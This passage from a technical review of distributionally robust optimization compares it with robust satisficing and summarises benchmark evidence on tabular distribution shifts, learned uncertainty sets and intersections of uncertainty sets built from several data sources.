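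Setting $r=0$ gives the bound for ERM. Until the ball reaches $Q$, increasing the radius by one unit lowers the first term by $L$. The bound therefore improves only if the penalty grows more slowly than $Lr$, which requires $\theta_P$ to be less sensitive to changes in the data than the most sensitive permitted model. If $\theta_P$ is the most sensitive, the penalty can cancel the whole gain.

### Robust satisficing

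Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023. Instead of a radius, the modeller names an acceptable loss $\tau$. The method then finds the model whose loss rises most slowly above $\tau$ as the distribution moves away from the training data:

$$\min_{\theta,\,k\ge0}\;k\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\le\tau+k\,d(Q,P)\quad\text{for every }Q.$$

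The robust satisficing guarantee holds at any distance $d(P,Q)$. If $\tau$ exceeds the lowest attainable training loss by $\varepsilon$, its bound replaces the first two terms of the DRO bound with $k\,d(P,Q)+\varepsilon$. The smallest feasible $k$ is at most $L$. Robust satisficing thus reduces how fast the bound grows with distance, whereas DRO reduces the distance that counts towards the bound.

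In an example from the paper, every training point is $z=1$ and every deployment point is $z=a$. The decision $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is $|1-xz|$. ERM chooses $x=1$, which has no training loss, and DRO makes the same choice for any radius below 1. Robust satisficing chooses $x=1-\varepsilon$, which has some training loss but a smaller slope in $z$. The table uses radius $r=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.6$.

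| Deployment value $a$ | Loss of ERM and DRO | DRO bound | Loss of satisficing | Satisficing bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In this example, ERM's bound equals its actual loss and the DRO bound is never lower, so the DRO bound is no reason to prefer DRO to ERM. Satisficing does better under large shifts and worse when there is no shift.

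Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for convex problems, DRO with a suitable radius $r$ gives the same solution as the other method with a chosen $\tau$. In the example, that radius is exactly 1, at which every decision has the same worst-case risk. In practice, the two methods differ in the information the modeller uses to set $r$ or $\tau$.

### When only the size or only the direction is known

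A modeller who knows the distance $d(P,Q)$ but not the direction of the shift can use that distance as the DRO radius. For robust satisficing, Li and colleagues set $\tau$ to the worst-case risk of the ERM model over the same ball. The two methods' penalties then agree up to sampling error. The comparison favours DRO because the ball contains $Q$, which makes DRO's distance term zero, whereas the satisficing bound retains $k\,d(P,Q)$.

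The test case is a newsvendor who stocks two products. Demand for each has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. Each leftover unit costs 1, each unit short costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2, and the shelves hold 105 units in total. An ordinary Wasserstein ball adds the same penalty to every order here, so DRO reduces to ERM. The test therefore uses a set that contains only normal distributions whose mean has moved by at most $r$. This set has parameter convexity but not mixture convexity.

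Over 500 random directions for each size of shift, DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing, and its advantage over ERM grew with the size of the shift. DRO helps on average because shortages of product 2 are so expensive, but it does worse than ERM on some shifts. With unlimited training data, a radius of 16 raises the order for product 2 from about 52 to 57 and lowers the order for product 1 from about 51 to 48. If mean demand then rises by 16 for product 2 alone, the expected cost is 73 under ERM and 51 under DRO. If mean demand rises by 16 for product 1 alone, the expected cost is 47 under ERM and 61 under DRO.

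Robust satisficing did worse than ERM overall, but this result is hard to interpret because the problem as written doesn't determine which order to place. When mean demand rises far enough, costs grow at the same maximum rate of about 5.8 per unit whatever the order, so $k$ can't be smaller than that. Every order with an expected training cost of at most $\tau$ achieves this minimum. The results must therefore depend on how the software chose among these orders or on some limit on the means.

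If the modeller knows the direction but must guess the size, the comparison can favour satisficing instead. If the guess $r$ is less than the true distance $D$, DRO's distance term is at least $L(D-r)$, while satisficing's is $kD$. Satisficing's term is sure to be no larger than DRO's when $r/D\le1-k/L$. If $k$ is 60% of $L$, this means the guess must be at most 40% of the true size. The penalty also favours satisficing, because it sets $\tau$ from the loss under the guessed shift rather than under the worst distribution at that distance.

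In the newsvendor simulation, the true shift was 16 and the guesses ranged from about 5 to 64. When extra demand fell mainly on product 2, DRO and satisficing could both improve on ERM if the guess was much too small, and satisficing could do better than DRO. When the guess was too large, DRO did better than satisficing, though its losses also rose. When extra demand fell mainly on product 1, satisficing got worse quickly as the guess grew, while DRO stayed close to ERM until the guess was far too large.

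In a second application, ten stores can order stock in advance, move it between stores later, or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand at each store has mean 20 and variance 50. The true shift has length 4 across all ten stores, or about 1.3 units each if spread evenly. Both robust methods generally cost less than ERM when the guess was too small, and satisficing cost least when it was much too small. When the guess was too large, the result depended on the price of advance orders. At 5 per unit, DRO bought far too much and cost more than either alternative. At 20 per unit, it overbought less and could cost less than satisficing. Satisficing was usually better at all three prices tested when judged by the 95th percentile of costs instead of the mean.

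### Setting the radius without that knowledge

Much of the statistical theory on choosing a radius does not help with shifts, because it ties the radius to the sample size, and the shift from one hospital to another does not get smaller when the first hospital collects more records. Li and colleagues point out that most guarantees require the radius to shrink towards zero as the sample grows, because its purpose is to cover sampling error. A classical choice for Wasserstein balls shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ in $d>2$ dimensions, so with ten variables, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

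Modellers can instead imitate a shift within the training data. Jo and colleagues arrange the members of each group along a line so that similar examples are close together, then hold out the first or last fifth for validation. They choose the radius that gives the smallest group the best accuracy on the held-out examples. This method needs no data from the new setting and is more informative than validation on a random sample, which contains no shift. But it assumes that differences within the training data resemble the coming shift in kind and size.

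A rough estimate of the radius may be enough if the modeller already knows what will change. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) tests a method for handling changes in class frequencies on an image data set with 100 classes of unequal size. When the evaluation radius was 1.0, training radii from 0.5 to 1.0 were often among the best settings. The uncertainty set contained only changes in class frequencies, so a poor choice of radius could not add unrelated corruptions.

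### What changes in real tabular data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the WhyShift benchmark from US census data and traffic records. They used it to compare 22 methods, including DRO, tree ensembles, and methods for fairness and unbalanced data, in more than 86,000 configurations. They wanted to know whether models fail because the inputs change or because the relation between inputs and labels changes, which they call a $Y|X$-shift.

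They separate the two causes with a decomposition from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky's *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It compares the two relations only on a shared population of inputs that are reasonably common in both settings. Suppose that 80% of patients in training are young, compared with 20% at the new hospital. The shared population is then half young and half old. Suppose also that a model's error rate for young patients is 10% in both settings, but for old patients it is 20% in training and 40% at the new hospital.

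| Step | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Move from the training population to the shared one | 12% | 15% |
| Change the relation between inputs and labels | 15% | 25% |
| Move from the shared population to the new one | 25% | 34% |

The changed relation accounts for 10 of the 22 points. This share depends on which population is used for the middle step. It would be 16 points with the new hospital's population and 4 with the training population.

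Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of training and target populations between which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. They attribute 80% of these falls primarily to $Y|X$-shifts. Their more detailed count finds that $Y|X$-shifts caused more than half of the fall in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The two counts don't quite match, but in both, $Y|X$-shifts are the main cause of most of the falls. Both counts cover only shifts that caused a large fall.

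The table shows eight settings. Its last column shows how well a model's training accuracy predicts its target accuracy, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one.

| Task and shift | Points of accuracy lost | Part due to the changed relation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
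| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Where changes in the inputs caused most of the drop in performance, the models that did best in training usually did best after the shift. Training accuracy was a poor guide in the other cases. The ranking of methods also changed from one shift to another. DRO was sensitive to its settings and gave no consistent gain, while methods for fairness and unbalanced data performed about as well as XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble.

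Liu and colleagues checked five common comparisons between demographic groups in older benchmarks, including one on COMPAS. They found that a model trained on the largest group was nearly as good for the smallest group as a model trained on that group itself. The relation between inputs and labels barely differed between the groups, so success on such data is weak evidence that a method protects against $Y|X$-shifts, which the basic form of marginal DRO does not cover.

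The findings may not carry over to images either. Zeng, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts*, examined 7,650 pairs from three tabular data sets and again found $Y|X$-shifts more prevalent, whereas input changes dominate in image data. A census record omits much that affects income, while a photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it.

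XGBoost predicted income with 81.7% accuracy in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added an omitted language variable, accuracy rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico and barely changed in California, at 81.8%. This removed about four fifths of the gap without any robust training. They found the variable by looking for people for whom the California and Puerto Rico relations predicted different incomes. Many of these people worked in jobs that depend on language.

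### Which design choice mattered most

The same group then examined DRO itself. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* analyses 10,000 DRO models trained on census data. It relates accuracy on the target states to the model class (trees, linear models or neural networks), the type and radius of the uncertainty set, the strength of the $Y|X$-shift, and whether the researchers chose settings by average or worst validation performance. The analysis also allows for differences between tasks and states.

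The class of model mattered most, far more than the uncertainty set, and trees did best. The set helped on one task but not on another, and DRO was unreliable even when the researchers measured accuracy only in the worst state. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark to eight data sets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods again performed no better than ordinary ones, and both the class of model and how settings were chosen mattered more than the set or its radius.

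Independent evidence supports the result about trees. In 2022, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt trained more than 340,000 configurations on eight tabular data sets and found that tree-based models performed well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for fairness or robustness. A modeller with tabular data should therefore probably try a good tree ensemble before tuning an uncertainty set.

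Namkoong also found that the worst-case distribution for a DRO model trained on California did not match any actual target state. For the health insurance task, training tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution of a KL ball improved the lowest accuracy across 50 target states. DRO accepts some loss of overall accuracy in exchange for such gains, but here overall accuracy on the target states fell a lot. Outliers may partly explain the drop, as in the COMPAS experiments of Zhai and colleagues.

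### The convenience objection

Namkoong attributes these results to an arbitrary choice of set, "primarily driven by mathematical convenience". Researchers define a ball, derive its dual and leave the modeller to decide whether the ball resembles any shift that might occur. Namkoong wants them to start from observed shifts instead and to model the set as carefully as they model the data.

The benchmarks largely support this criticism of off-the-shelf balls, but the harm comes from the implausible distributions a ball contains, not from its convexity. By the hull theorem, adding every mixture of plausible distributions leaves the worst-case risk unchanged. The remedy is therefore to choose better distributions and keep the convex hull.

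A modeller might do this by allowing only certain variables to shift. Namkoong reports trials in which researchers built sets from the variables that differed most between age groups, or from the relation between income and insurance, which changed most between Nebraska and Louisiana. Performance varied a lot with the variables they included. Structure can therefore matter, but choosing it well takes evidence about the shift. In these trials the evidence came from the target population, and a modeller with data from the target could also train on it directly. Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation sample from the target was very helpful.

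### Sets learned from data

A model can also predict how large the set should be. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) does this for a portfolio of 20 American shares. A neural network predicts seven scenarios for the next day's returns, which form the centre of a Wasserstein ball, and a second network predicts the ball's radius $\rho$ from market conditions. For a portfolio with weights $w$ and predicted mean returns $\hat\mu$, duality reduces the worst-case expected return to $\hat\mu^\top w-\rho\|w\|_2$. The penalty $\rho\|w\|_2$ is smallest for equal weights, so a larger radius means more diversification. The problem remains convex for any given forecast and radius.

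Guo tested the portfolios over 515 trading days.

| Method | Annual return | Worst month | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without robustness | −25.2% | −17.4% | – |
| Ball around past returns | 4.6% | −6.0% | 7.9 |
| Equal weights | 6.9% | −7.3% | – |
| Forecast with learned radius | 26.3% | −7.0% | 24.3 |
| Forecast with fixed radius | 27.5% | −7.1% | 35.4 |

Adding a ball to the forecast had an enormous effect, but learning its radius had almost none. The learned radius was smaller on average, though it is hard to interpret as a distance between returns, because a radius of 24 in the formula would overwhelm daily returns of a few per cent and force nearly equal weights. The program must therefore have rescaled it. The radius was meant to cover 90% of forecast errors but covered only 75.5%. Guo accepts this in exchange for better decisions and suggests a later correction if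 coverage matters. When Guo removed the part of training that calibrates the radius, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year, so a learned set depends heavily on how the modeller trains it.

### Intersections of sets

Several imperfect data sources can together narrow down a distribution that no single source describes well. A small hospital might have a few records of its own, many from a large medical centre with different patients, and some published averages. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build one uncertainty set per source and keep only the distributions that belong to all of them. The type of set can match the source's flaw, with a $W_\infty$ ball for bounded measurement errors, a total variation ball for outliers, or a Wasserstein ball that limits root-mean-square movement for data from a different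 population.

The intersection of convex sets is convex. In the two-group example, suppose one source puts the share between 5% and 30% and another puts it between 20% and 60%. The smallest interval containing both ranges is 5% to 60%, and DRO over it gives $\theta=0.5$ with a worst-case risk of 0.25. The intersection is 20% to 30%, and DRO over it gives $\theta=0.3$ with a worst-case risk of 0.21.

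Intersecting intervals is easy, but the worst case over an intersection is generally hard to compute. The intersection is convex but may have no short description. For Wasserstein balls around samples, known exact methods must consider every combination of one data point from each source, so three sources with 1,000 points each produce a billion combinations. Even deciding whether balls that limit the root-mean-square movement share any distribution is NP-hard if the number of sources and variables can grow.

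Şen and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound. The principle is to split the loss into functions $g_1,\dots,g_K$, one for each set $\mathcal{B}_k$, whose sum is at least the loss everywhere. For any $Q$ in the intersection,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\sum_k\mathbb{E}_Q[g_k]\;\le\;\sum_k\sup_{Q'\in\mathcal{B}_k}\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[g_k].$$

Each term on the right involves only one set. Their exact reformulation likewise has one worst-case problem per set, linked by a constraint on unknown functions. Restricting those functions to a simple form makes the reformulation tractable and can only raise the bound, so the result never underestimates the worst case.

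The approximation stayed close to the exact value wherever both could be computed. It also works with neural networks, though training then finds only an approximately stationary point. In a test that trained a classifier from noisy averages and histograms, it roughly halved the gap to the best attainable performance, compared with training over a single set. This approach is the most promising reply to the convenience objection, because each set is justified and the problem stays computable. However, the modeller must still choose a radius for every source, and the guarantee is lost if even one set excludes the deployment distribution.
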